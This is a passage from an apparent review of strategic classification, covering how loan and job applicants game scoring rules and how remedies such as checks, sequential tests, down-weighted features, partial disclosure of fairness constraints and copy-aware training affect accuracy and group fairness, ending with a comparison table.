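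Checks can themselves make the TPRs unequal. If 10% of the qualified people whom the lender would accept in group B can't document their income, perhaps because they work for cash, and only 2% in group A can't, the TPRs fall from 50% in both groups to 45% in B and 49% in A. Checks also don't prevent gaming that involves no lie. For example, they won't catch someone who opens a second credit card to lower the share of their available credit they use, because the card is real.

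The order of the checks matters too. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) studies applicants who have to pass several tests one after another. For example, a lender might first ask for 1,000 dollars in savings and later ask the applicant to have paid off 1,000 dollars of card debt. An applicant with 1,000 dollars can show the savings at the first stage, then use them to pay off the card before the second. Passing both tests at once would take 2,000 dollars.

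In one of Cohen and colleagues' numerical examples, an applicant's cost of passing two tests is 1.41 if they are given at once and 1.25 if they are given in sequence. The saving can be far larger when the tests reward changes in nearly opposite directions. A final check of all the requirements together would remove this loophole. But they also find that a firm that designs its tests to keep out every unqualified person can accept more qualified people by testing in sequence. Every applicant in their model has the same costs, so it doesn't cover differences between groups.

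Another option is to stop using the features that are easiest to change. This reduces accuracy, and may reduce it more for one group than the other. In the running example, qualified applicants score 20 points more than unqualified ones on average in both groups. Suppose that without the gameable features the difference falls to 15 points in A and 10 in B, because the lender has less other information about B. If the lender keeps both FPRs at 2.3%, the TPRs fall from 50% to 30.9% in A and 15.9% in B. The lender could keep both TPRs at 50%, but would then approve 6.7% of A's defaulters and 15.9% of B's. A would lose more accuracy than B if A's qualified applicants stood out mainly on the gameable features.

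Reducing the weight of a feature is less drastic than dropping it. In Nairobi, Björkegren and colleagues reduced weights according to how easily people could change each kind of phone use, and their adjusted rule predicted more accurately than a standard one when they disclosed the formula. They measured overall prediction error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the adjustment would bring two groups' TPRs closer together.

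### Applicants who learn the rule or copy others

Most of these remedies assume that applicants know the rule. Lv and colleagues suggest that an institution should publish only a list of fairness constraints it might be using, for example demographic parity, equalised odds, equal precision and none at all. Applicants begin by thinking each equally likely and revise their beliefs after every decision. For a constraint m, the new belief is proportional to

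old belief in m × (chance of the observed decision under m)^η,

where η determines how strongly people react. Suppose an applicant is accepted, and acceptance had an 80% chance under demographic parity and a 40% chance under each of the others. With η = 1, the applicant's belief in demographic parity rises from 25% to 40%. With η = 0.5, it rises to 32%.

The paper proves that this partial secrecy leads to a smaller expected gap between groups than full disclosure, and that it admits more qualified people than full secrecy, once the cost of gaming is taken into account. But it also proves that applicants eventually become almost certain of the true constraint, as long as the constraints lead to noticeably different decisions. Any advantage that depends on secrecy should therefore fade.

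The simulations are consistent with this. In one test, the gap in acceptance rates rose from 17.0 points in round 5 to 18.8 in round 40 when people learned slowest, and from 18.2 to 19.6 when they learned fastest. Learning also increased the share of qualified people accepted, even as it widened the gap. Few people apply for a loan 40 times, but applicants could learn from one another. The main results concern acceptance rates, so they provide little evidence about equal opportunity.

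*Beyond Independent Manipulation* assumes that applicants copy similar people who have already been accepted, and its training method simulates this copying. The method randomly replaces 20% of the people each applicant can see, because the institution doesn't know whom applicants will copy. It also adds a penalty for treating similar people differently.

On seven data sets, one of them synthetic, a classifier trained for ordinary gaming typically lost 2 to 4% of its accuracy when applicants copied each other. On the synthetic data, the new method was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the ordinary classifier, and the rate of inconsistent decisions about similar people fell from 10.2% to 5.1%. The experiments did not measure gaps in true-positive rates between groups. Copying could easily create such a gap, because applicants from a group with few accepted members have fewer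 people to copy.

### What each remedy needs

The next table lists the information each remedy requires. Only the Nairobi experiment observed real people gaming a rule designed to resist it.

| Remedy | What the institution must know | Uses each applicant's group? | Tested on real applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset thresholds | Honest scores, and how far each group can move | Yes | No |
| Accept more people | The same, and what extra defaults cost | Only with separate thresholds | No; simulated gaming on real records |
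| Limit the difference in cost | The range of gaming prices in each group | Yes | No; real records with assumed prices |
| Minimise the worst group's error | Gaming costs in each group, and group membership in the training data | No | No; simulated gaming on real records |
| Edit every résumé | Which editing tools applicants use | No | No; real résumés |
| Random cut-off that applicants can't see | The price of a point for those who game most easily | Only with separate cut-offs | No; theory only |
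| Random threshold that applicants can see | Gaming costs and the distribution of scores | Only with a group constraint | No; simulated gaming on real records |
| Check claims | Documents or outside records | No | Not in these studies |
| Give easily gamed features less weight | The cost of changing each feature | No | Yes, in Nairobi, for prediction error only |
| Publish only a list of possible constraints | How quickly applicants learn | Depends on the constraint | No; simulated applicants |
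| Train for copying | Which accepted people applicants can see | No | No; simulated applicants |
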